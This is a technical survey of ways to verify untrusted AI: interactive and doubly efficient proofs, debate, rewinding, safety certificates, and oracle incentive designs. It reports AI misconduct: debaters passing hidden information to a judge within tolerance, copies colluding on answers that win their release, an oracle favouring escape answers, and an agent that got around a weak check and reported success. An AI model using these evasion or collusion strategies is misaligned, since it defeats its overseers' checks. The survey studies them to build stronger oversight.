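Soundness does not guarantee that an honest AI could carry out its side of the conversation. The essay's author was unsure how much work this takes, and worried that the extra burden might make the method useless or handicap a team trying to be safe. The proof that IP equals PSPACE shows only that a computer with limited memory can work out the prover's replies, and the essay acknowledges that this may take exponentially long.

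An AI can find a solution by following hunches and ignoring almost all the possibilities, but to prove through the sum-check that there is none, it has to send polynomials whose coefficients summarise all of them. Even when the total is 0, the intermediate values are not, as with −12 and −6 in the small example. Adding up 2¹⁰⁰ terms directly at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 40,000 years. An AI might therefore be certain from a clever argument that no solution exists and still be unable to calculate its first message. If it can write the argument as a short formal proof, the operators don't need the sum-check. It is an open question whether some other protocol would let a prover confirm coNP claims with only the ability to solve NP problems.

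Doubly efficient proofs are meant to remedy this by limiting the work of both the prover and the verifier. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proved the main theorem, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) restates its bounds on this work. The theorem applies to computations by a circuit of S gates in D layers with a regular enough layout. The prover's work is at most a fixed power of S. The verifier's work grows roughly as n + D, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the input. The protocol starts with a claim about the output and uses a sum-check to reduce it to a claim about the layer below. It repeats this step down to the input, which the verifier can read directly.

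So a prover that has carried out a computation can prove the result with a reasonable amount of extra work. The theorem doesn't make the computation shorter. One example is the claim that no circuit of 250 gates multiplies two 8-bit numbers. At about 20 bits per gate, a circuit description has 5,000 bits, so a direct search would cover 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵. A circuit that tested them all in parallel would have few layers, and the verifier's work would be manageable, but no prover could do its part. A prover could rule out every 40-bit key that might unlock a message, because there are only about a trillion of them.

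Guaranteed canonical solutions are therefore available mainly where exhaustive search is feasible, which is where operators least need a very capable AI. If the AI has a faster method that excludes many candidates at once, it can partly get around this limit by submitting a formal proof that the method is correct, then a doubly efficient proof that the method ran and found nothing. The essay also suggests asking the oracle for better proof protocols if the existing ones become a bottleneck.

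### Questions that depend on human judgement

All these protocols need a question with an exact mathematical definition. Chen and colleagues give an example without one, in which a language model drafts a long legal contract and only an expert can judge whether each passage is right. The goal is for the verifier to consult the expert as rarely as possible. Theorists represent the expert, or an outside database, as a black box that every party can query but none can look inside. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same black box, whatever its contents.

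The theorem that IP equals PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when everyone has access to a black box. Suppose g(x, y) is an expert's verdict on a contract that includes clause A if x = 1 and clause B if y = 1. The expert can judge all four contracts, but the sum-check ends by evaluating g(4, 2), and no contract corresponds to x = 4. The verifier could fit a polynomial to the verdicts, but it would need all four, or 2ⁿ with n optional clauses. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ, with probability 1, when the black box is random.

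In his slides for the talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) recommended that safety researchers rely on results that relativize. He knew that a single agent could reach PSPACE through Shamir's theorem, but he distrusted the algebra because a machine-learning system that plays Go well only on reasonable boards will play badly once the protocol has turned the board into polynomials over a finite field. So besides the prover's workload, there is the problem that an AI's skill at a task may not carry over to the algebraic version of it. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team later held that an interactive proof must relativize to matter for AI safety. This requirement applies only to questions that involve human judgement or outside data, so a verifier that tests multiplier circuits doesn't need to meet it.

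### Debate: a second prover in place of algebra

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, avoided the algebra by adding a second prover. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements to win a judge's verdict.

One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when in fact there are six. Bob asks her to divide her total, and she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. He challenges the upper half, which contains only two. She then claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and he challenges the last four numbers. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16, and he challenges the final pair. She has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can see that neither is. The judge has only added a few small numbers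 and checked whether one or two numbers are prime. For all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 such steps, whereas the best method the paper cites for computing the count needs on the order of 10¹⁵.

Bob is necessary because Alice's lie affects only one number. A judge who chose halves at random would reach that number with probability 1/16 here, and with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰ in the larger case. The sum-check doesn't need Bob because the polynomials spread a single false value over almost every point the verifier might check. Debate needs no polynomials, so its last step can be a question that a human expert can answer.

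Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debate with an efficient judge can answer every question in PSPACE. The proof is short because such a question has the form of a game: there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂, and so on, until an efficient test decides who has won. Alice chooses the moves after "there is", Bob chooses those after "for every", and the judge runs the test. The same proof works when the test uses a black box, so the theorem relativizes.

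Their debaters have unlimited computing power, whereas *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates in which the honest side has a winning strategy that it can carry out within a bounded running time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read, which can be very few. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other, Bob, points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The paper proves that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

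These theorems assume that one side argues for the truth as well as anyone could. Irving and colleagues reduce this to the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treat whether that holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In his slides, Irving describes a case closely related to the unproved no. Alice says that there are no black swans, since otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob replies that he cannot find one but that they may still exist. Alice wins under the rules of the theoretical game, but Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is good at finding swans.

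In a debate, Alice doesn't have to do the prover's work. She can defend the claim that no 250-gate multiplier exists by challenging Bob to produce one. But the judge then depends on Bob being able and willing to search for it, and the interactive proof was meant to remove this kind of dependence. If Alice and Bob are copies of one untrustworthy system, they may also have reasons to cooperate against the judge.

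### Returning to one prover

A single prover cannot convince an efficient verifier of the result of every computation that queries a black box. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some t-step computations that query a black box with random answers, no protocol works if the number of queries the verifier makes grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

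The reason is that one answer can decide the outcome. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all its 1,000 clauses are, and one is bad. A prover can lie about that clause and report truthfully on the rest. A verifier that asks the expert about 50 random clauses finds the lie only 5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues recover single-prover proofs by restricting the computation or the black box. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. If the prover claims a false output for such a computation, more than a fraction ε of its reported answers must be wrong, so random checks will probably find one. With ε = 1%, 459 random checks have more than a 99% chance of finding a wrong answer, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten billion.

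The prover must not be able to adjust its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. The simplest version of the protocol prevents this with cryptography, in three steps:

1. The prover lists every query to the black box with its answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list.
2. It proves that the computation, run with the answers on the list, gives the claimed output.
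3. The verifier picks random entries, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same queries to the black box.

Other versions replace the fingerprint with methods that work even against provers with unlimited computing power. For table entries that contain σ, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ. When later queries depend on earlier answers, d is the number of levels of queries.

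| Setting | Verifier's queries to the black box | Provers it resists |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, with all queries fixed in advance | Proportional to σ/ε | All |
| ε-robust, with d levels of queries | Proportional to σd/ε, apart from logarithmic factors | All |
| ε-robust, using cryptography | Proportional to 1/ε | Those with limited computing power |
| Any computation, if the black box is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Those with limited computing power |

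A single query is enough in the last row because a low-degree polynomial spreads errors as the sum-check does. If any of the prover's answers are wrong, the polynomial that encodes them is wrong at almost every point, so checking one random point almost always reveals the error. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard construction turns any database into such a polynomial, but someone still has to evaluate it at the random point, which generally means going through the whole database. No such polynomial is available for a human expert.

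They defend the robustness assumption by arguing that people make mistakes, so an output that a few wrong judgements would overturn isn't very meaningful anyway. They also suggest creating robustness by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works for questions such as whether most readers would find a summary accurate, but it doesn't help with the contract. If nine experts judge each of the 1,000 clauses, changing five of the 9,000 answers can still reverse the result, so ε is below 1/1,800. The verifier would need on the order of 2,000 checks, more than asking one expert about every clause. Many safety questions have this form, including whether a program contains any exploitable flaw.

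The assumption also allows little honest error, because the verifier rejects if any answer it checks differs from the black box's. An AI that honestly reports its predictions of the expert's judgements, with 99.9% accuracy, would fail at least one of 459 checks about 37% of the time. A more tolerant test could accept a few mismatches, but it would need more queries.

### Rewinding the prover and signing the answers

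Operators of a boxed AI can save its state and restore it, a power that classical theory does not give the verifier. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this power instead of a cryptographic fingerprint. Each time the verifier requests an entry from the prover's list, it first restores the prover to its state just after making the list. The prover therefore has no record of the verifier's other requests and cannot fit one answer to another. For robust computations, the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, and the prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation and to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

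This suits a boxed AI well, because the guarantee holds only if the prover cannot store notes anywhere the operators do not rewind. It also avoids the difficulty that made Christiano withdraw his argument about separate genies. Coordination between restored copies does not break the guarantee, since the theorem covers every strategy in which an answer depends only on the restored state and the current question.

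Guan and colleagues also implemented the protocol. Their black box was a simple classifier that identifies handwritten digits from six pixels, and the computations they tested called it between 256 and 67 million times. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries at every size, with a chance of error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. After a one-time preparation, verification was faster than running the computation directly when the computation made more than about seven million calls, and it took an eighth of the time at the largest size. As a further reason to avoid cryptography, they cite AI-discovered refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard SAT problems are, and a faster algorithm, based on those refutations, for the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

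In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) extend the cryptographic approach with a prover that keeps a short proof of its computation so far and updates the proof after each step. This would suit an AI that works on a task over many exchanges. For robust computations, checking the proof takes a secret key and a number of queries proportional to λ/ε, where λ sets the level of security. The key hides which answers the verifier will check. They also show that a verifier without secrets or random choices cannot work with both few queries and short public parameters, even when the computation only takes a majority vote.

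The robustness condition is unnecessary if the black box signs its answers. The expert or database attaches a digital signature to each answer, and the proof shows that the computation used only signed answers. Anyone can then check the proof without consulting the black box, even when a single answer decides the result. This saves work for later auditors, but in the contract example the expert would still have to make and sign all 1,000 verdicts. Random checks reduce the expert's work by letting the AI predict most of the answers.

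### What a correct verdict can still carry

When a person takes part in the checking, the conversation is also an output. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that tries to win and also has a hidden aim, such as passing information to the judge. Many different true arguments can win the same debate, so the debater can choose the ones that serve its hidden aim. Neither a correct verdict nor a rule against false statements prevents this.

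They analyse a debate in which Alice reports, for each step of a long computation, the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob can dispute a report, but the judge overrules Alice only if she is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, she can shift each report slightly up or down depending on a secret yes-or-no fact. The information she passes grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the judge has the whole secret. Suppose the judge sees only the resulting bits, each of which would otherwise be a fair coin toss. A shift of 1/1,200 then reveals about two millionths of a bit per round. Alice would need roughly half a million rounds to convey a single bit, which is slow for a human conversation but not for a long computation.

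As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob look for deviations that persist over a sliding window of rounds, and reduce the weight of a debater that keeps deviating. This makes the judge's work harder and limits the strategy they studied, but does not make the transcript confidential.

An IP-oracle AI avoids the problem when its verifier is a program, because nobody reads the conversation. Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol for queries fixed in advance also largely avoids it. The expert sees some questions, but the computation determines their wording and the verifier confirms that the AI has not altered them. If later queries depend on earlier answers, a dishonest AI might change a few answers to influence what the expert reads next, and random checks could miss so few changes.

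A zero-knowledge proof would prevent the leak, since it reveals only that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that such proofs are impossible in general for computations that consult a random black box, but possible, with an efficient prover and verifier, when the black box signs its answers.

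## Theorems on certifying that a design is safe

The most ambitious use of a verifier is to approve another AI. An untrusted system would submit a complete design with a proof that the design is safe, and the operators would run the design only if the verifier accepted the proof. This lets a whole program out of the box to act or give advice, whereas a verified yes lets out only a single bit, so nearly all the protection has to come from what the proof establishes.

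### An encrypted box with a test for friendliness

Paul Christiano proposed this in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), shortly before he described his procedure for extracting proofs. He assumed that researchers had already found a class of "certifiably friendly" systems, whose good behaviour a program can verify automatically. His scheme relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program, its data and its results all stay encrypted:

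1. The operators run the untrusted AI in encrypted form for a limited time, then destroy it and keep its encrypted output.
2. They apply the friendliness test to that output, still in encrypted form, and decrypt one bit, the verdict.
3. If the verdict is yes, they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

The encryption guards against leaks through heat or radio emissions from the hardware. If the AI could affect its surroundings in a detectable way, an observer could tell its encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. According to the 2024 essay *FHE can't save us*, running a program under this encryption takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running it normally. At the upper figure, a day's work would take the same hardware about 2,700 years.

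The friendliness test is the weaker part of the scheme. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a hostile superintelligence's design before they could build a friendly AI themselves. The proof methods the commenter had in mind would preserve trusted programmers' intentions as a simple starting program modified itself a billion times, but would not work on a finished machine from an enemy.

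The reply was that the verifier could accept only programs that come with a derivation from a program already known to be friendly, with each step preserving friendliness, so it wouldn't have to judge arbitrary code. Rejecting a good design would only waste an opportunity, but accepting a bad one could be fatal, and a superintelligence would be looking for a case that the test gets wrong. Christiano later wrote that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the idea.

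### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Computability theory, which studies what programs can work out given unlimited time, limits any such test. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses D to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If D answers yes, G loops forever, and if D answers no, G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

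The same limit applies to safety. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one can write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w, with no effect on the outside world.
2. If the simulation stops, perform a forbidden action.

The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w. A test that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

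Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For the proof, suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything visible lacks the property. Choose any program q that has the property, and change the second step above to "behave like q". The new program has the property exactly when M stops on w. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

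The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to open a network connection, which a checker can easily determine. It is also still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. A test that accepts only programs without a forbidden instruction never accepts an unsafe one, but it rejects safe programs that contain the instruction and never reach it.

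If operators are allowed to modify a program they receive, they can wrap it in an interpreter that carries out its instructions one at a time and skips the forbidden one. The wrapped program is safe whatever the original contains, and it behaves the same way as the original if the original was safe. Proving this requires examining only the interpreter. But the method works only if the interpreter can recognise the forbidden action when it comes up, and harming people is not a single instruction that an interpreter could recognise and skip.

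### The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) base their main theorem on a two-step program whose second step is an explicit routine that harms humans. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. They then assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that containment is incomputable. In practice, they expect at best a small but positive error rate.

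This conclusion depends on requiring the control to permit every harmless run. A control that permits a run only after checking a proof that it is harmless can avoid permitting harmful runs. Its only errors are then refusals of harmless runs, though there will be many of them. The theorem therefore rules out only containment that never refuses a harmless run, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

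*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and considered restricted classes of programs useless here, because a superintelligence would be written in a general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input.

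But a program's generality alone does not prevent proofs about its behaviour. The wrapping interpreter can simulate any program, yet it provably never performs the forbidden action. The more serious problem, which the interpreter leaves open, is how to define harm in terms a program can recognise. CSER also accepts that the consequences of an AI may be too complex to predict in practice, even where no theorem rules out predicting them.

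### Safe programs that no certificate covers

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a verifier cannot certify every safe program, even if it only has to check proofs and not find them. He considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper accepts a certificate only if a checking procedure that always finishes approves it. Certificates may be of any length and come from any source, so the result holds even if an all-knowing AI supplies them.

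| Rule | Does every violation have a certificate? | Does every compliant program have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output for either of two secrets | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

If a program violates the safety rule, the number of steps it runs before performing the forbidden action certifies the violation. If every safe program had a certificate too, a gatekeeper could run any program while searching through all possible certificates, and either the run or the search would eventually show whether the program is safe. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some safe programs have no certificate. For confidentiality, two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and when one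 stops growing, there is no general way to tell whether the program has finished or is just slow. A program violates the response rule by never responding to an input, and compliance covers infinitely many inputs, so no finite record can establish either.

A short, readable program may be safe without anyone yet being able to certify it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem in November 2026. A proof of the conjecture would certify that the program is safe.

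For every verifier that never accepts an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the verifier cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Since the verifier accepts no false certificates, the search never succeeds and the program never performs the action. Another verifier may be able to certify this program, but there will be a different safe program that it cannot certify.

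A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, since a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A machine with m bits of memory can pass through 2ᵐ states before it has to repeat one, so with only 100 bits an exhaustive check could take about 10³⁰ steps. An untrusted AI might shorten the work by supplying certificates. But if short, quickly checked certificates existed for both verdicts on every program, all problems solvable in exponential time would belong to NP, which remains an open question.

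Pérez-Acle also works out what a halting oracle would add. This is an oracle in the older technical sense, a black box that determines whether an ordinary program stops. It would decide the safety rule. The program could be modified to stop as soon as the original attempts the forbidden action and otherwise run forever, and the gatekeeper would ask whether the modified version ever stops. The halting oracle would not decide the response rule, which requires an answer on each of infinitely many inputs, or the confidentiality rule, which requires each item that one run publishes to appear eventually in the other. Deciding those two rules takes a stronger black box that solves the halting problem for programs equipped with the first one. An oracle AI running on a computer could not replace either box, because it is itself a program and Turing's proof applies to it.

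Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among programs of 24 instructions, an eight-step test run missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Runs of at least 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. These rates are a poor guide to programs from a hostile AI, which could delay the forbidden action past the end of any fixed test. A gatekeeper who accepts only programs proven safe is in a better position, because they would refuse any program that can't be certified, and an adversary would gain nothing by submitting one.

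How much refusals limit operators depends on the programs they need. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a decision can meet all its obligations if and only if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For a narrow task this can be easy. Programs that load a number and return it form such a set, but they are of little use. Among small finite-state machines, the rule "no forbidden action anywhere in the design" admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier makes the same compromise in practice when it checks small extension programs. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

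### Systems that answer correctly or abstain

The verifier in these theorems could itself be an AI that answers when it is sure and otherwise says "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, define three properties such a system might have:

- It is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- A group of people trusts it if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
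- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and at human level all at once. Their main example is the task of deciding whether a program stops on every input. For any system A, they construct a program G that takes another program P and a trace T, meaning a step-by-step record of a run of A:

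1. G checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops. If it is not, G stops.
2. If the record is valid, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and then outputs something different from P's result.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. Suppose A could reach this conclusion about G itself, with a trace T′. Given the pair (G, T′), G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A can never certify G, even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always stops.

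Humans have the advantage here because they assume that A is accurate, not because they reason better. A second AI that made the same assumption could write the same proof, and A itself could prove that G always stops if A is accurate. If the assumption is false, the human proof fails too. Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue that people can outreason every machine, and they point out that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a system fails it by missing a single problem. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because the retrained system has a new G.

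The result also applies to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. It still holds under a looser standard of accuracy, where A gives probabilities that must be within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. Since an accurate system has to abstain on some questions, operators cannot treat every abstention as a sign of bad faith.

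Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs like G, which consult the system judging them, may not be implausible once AI is general enough, though they look artificial. A self-improving design that used its own verifier to approve each successor would be close to such a program. Anyone proving that design safe would need to assume that the verifier never accepts a false proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so the assumption would have to come from outside the system.

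### Designs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a safety programme centred on refusing anything that comes without a proof. It builds on proof-carrying code, introduced by George Necula and Peter Lee in 1996, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to trust the program's author, because even a superintelligence cannot make a false theorem provable in a sound system. Checking is also quick. The paper cites a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

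Under their proposal, AI may discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof. People keep control of the specification, and AI does not write the proof-checker. They expected the certified systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings looked too messy to verify. AI would translate what a network had learned into that code. They acknowledged that this might already require human-level AI if the network had to explain its own knowledge, but hoped that a separate AI could extract it by studying the network from outside.

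Rice's theorem doesn't block this programme, because the programme doesn't require a method that can decide whether every program is safe. But one of its supporting arguments goes too far. Tegmark and Omohundro infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms, which is a stronger condition than being true of actual programs. The program that searches for its own safety certificate is safe, even though its safety can't be proved in the system it searches. For a computer with finite memory, a proof by exhaustive listing does exist, but it may be too long to write down. A missing proof is therefore a good reason to refuse a program, but it isn't evidence that the program has a flaw.

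Later work has tested the division of labour on conventional software. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis that treats verification as a route to trustworthy AI, reports that verified code had been rare because it took so much expert effort. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the theories, proofs and code for a set of verified checkers, which test the answers of untrusted solvers. A person set the aims and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. This relaxes the rule that AI must not write checkers, but only for checkers that are themselves formally verified.

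*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) departs further from the original idea. Its goal is a method that separates correct from incorrect programs with very high measured accuracy, for example 99.99%, and produces checkable explanations. Such a method would be valuable for auditing everyday code but much weaker protection against a superintelligent author, who could look for the one program in ten thousand that the method misjudges.

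### The gap between the model and the world

A formal proof establishes that a model of a program, running in a model of its environment, has a formally stated property. Either model, or the property, can differ from what the operators care about without invalidating the proof.

A valid proof may not show that a design is safe, because the property it proves may be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, and reports defects that the proofs missed. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a routine for deriving cryptographic keys passed every check with parts of its calculation transposed. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success. *CSLib* (2026), which describes a library of formalised computer science, warns that AI-written formal definitions may be faulty even when the proofs about them are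 sound. The library's developers have people review both.

These specifications concerned encoders and keys, for which experts largely agree on what counts as correct. Nobody has a comparable definition of a safe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed starting with easier requirements, such as that no one can access a computer without valid credentials, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". It is hard to find useful formal questions for any checked oracle, but a mistake matters more here because the answer is a program that will keep running.

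The model of the machine can be wrong too. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a rare instruction gradually charges a capacitor hidden in a chip until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logical design would not cover this, since the capacitor is not part of the logic. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to bound the errors of a formal model of physical hardware and how to prove that sensor readings are genuine. A certified controller that receives false readings can obey its specification and still do damage.

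With an honest designer, such gaps cause harm only by accident, but an untrusted AI could search for a design that satisfies the specification and exploits whatever the model leaves out. Requiring a canonical design would limit the AI's choice but would not fix a faulty specification. Narrower claims are safer to rely on because they leave less room for omissions. For example, proving that a program sends data over the network only through a given filter requires an accurate model of one computer, while proving that its advice will do no harm requires an accurate model of the people who follow it.

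## Incentive models of a system confined to a few bits

A verifier can't make an AI submit a correct proof, even though it can reject a false one. Whether an AI with its own aims would answer truthfully through a narrow channel depends on what it gains from each possible answer, including silence. Researchers have studied this with simple models in which the AI always does whatever gains it the most. They disagree mostly about what such an AI would want and whether its copies would act independently.

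### Taking the escape answer off the list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case oracle gives the escape answer e whenever it can. They assume the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. If the operators leave e off the list L of permitted answers, the oracle picks the answer in L with the highest expected reward.

That answer is only as truthful as the reward makes it. In one of their examples, L is a list of companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They act on the answer, wait a week, rank the companies and pay the oracle

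R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the rank of the company it named. With five companies on the list, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the second best earns 0.75, and naming the worst earns 0.

The operators can also reward the oracle according to their own judgement. To learn which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, they could fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, and later reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect a sufficiently intelligent oracle to work out what the operators want even if nobody has written it down. But subjective rewards favour projects that impress the operators, which may not be the best ones.

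Announcing an answer can also change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best with the oracle silent also scores best when it speaks. Suppose that company A's shares would rise by 4% and company B's by 3% without an announcement, and that the oracle's endorsement adds two percentage points. Whichever company the oracle names will then come first, A with 6% or B with 5%. Both answers earn the full reward, so the question is not top answer preserving, and the oracle can choose which company investors favour. If an endorsement added only half a point, B could reach no more than 3.5%, so A would be the only winning answer.

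Rewarding the oracle by percentage rise instead of by rank would make A the best answer again, because 6% is more than 5%. But if the list also included a small company whose shares would rise by 1% without an endorsement and by 11% with one, the oracle would name that company. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Even a one-bit answer can do this. If a trusted oracle answers "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the answer true. Mathematical questions don't have this problem, since no announcement can affect whether a circuit of 250 gates exists.

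The model also requires the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that added up its rewards over many questions might accept a lower reward for one answer to lead the operators toward something that would bring it more later. It could also give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its escape. Rubi and Johannes, who analysed how oracles might generalise from their training, use the term myopia for caring only about the next answer. They think that a safe oracle quite likely needs myopia and that many training procedures may produce it by default, but they don't know how to make it more likely.

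### Two safe halves of a dangerous answer

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators split a 10-bit answer between two oracles, and each oracle picks its half from a list L of 32 five-bit messages. The operators have checked those 32 messages, but they read a pair of them, and they haven't checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs in the set L × L.

A small example shows why the oracles might choose a bad pair. Suppose the correct answer is number 700 (10101 11100 in binary), and reading answer number 333 (01010 01101) would cause people to release both oracles. The operators can judge only the complete answer, and they give each oracle a reward of 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Release is worth 10 to each oracle.

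| | Second oracle sends 11100 | Second oracle sends 01101 |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle sends 10101 | 1 each | 0 each |
| First oracle sends 01010 | 0 each | 10 each |

If both oracles are honest, neither gains by changing its half alone. The same is true if both send the dangerous halves, but then each gets ten times the reward. An oracle expects more reward from sending its dangerous half if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the other will do the same. The two don't have to communicate, as long as each can work out that 333 is the number to aim for.

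Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first half before asking for the second. If the operators can confirm that 10101 is right, the first oracle gets a reward of 1 for sending it and nothing for sending 01010, whatever happens later. The operators give the first oracle its reward, shut it down, and only then run the second. The first half is now fixed at its correct value, so the second oracle can choose among only 32 complete answers (5 bits instead of 10).

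This works only for questions that divide into parts with separately checkable answers. If the 1,024 answers are numbered circuit designs and the operators want the best one, the first five bits of its number can't be checked without the rest. Extracting a solution bit by bit through a verifier is much easier to divide, because every yes comes with a certificate that the verifier checks immediately. The oracles could still collude on no answers, which come without a certificate.

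### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, limits the oracle's motive instead of its bandwidth. Now and then, say in 1% of cases, a random event E hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the oracle accordingly. In all other cases the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. The reward is

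R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, S is a score for accuracy, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. An answer can bring about an escape only if somebody reads it, and the oracle earns nothing in those cases, so e has lost its attraction.

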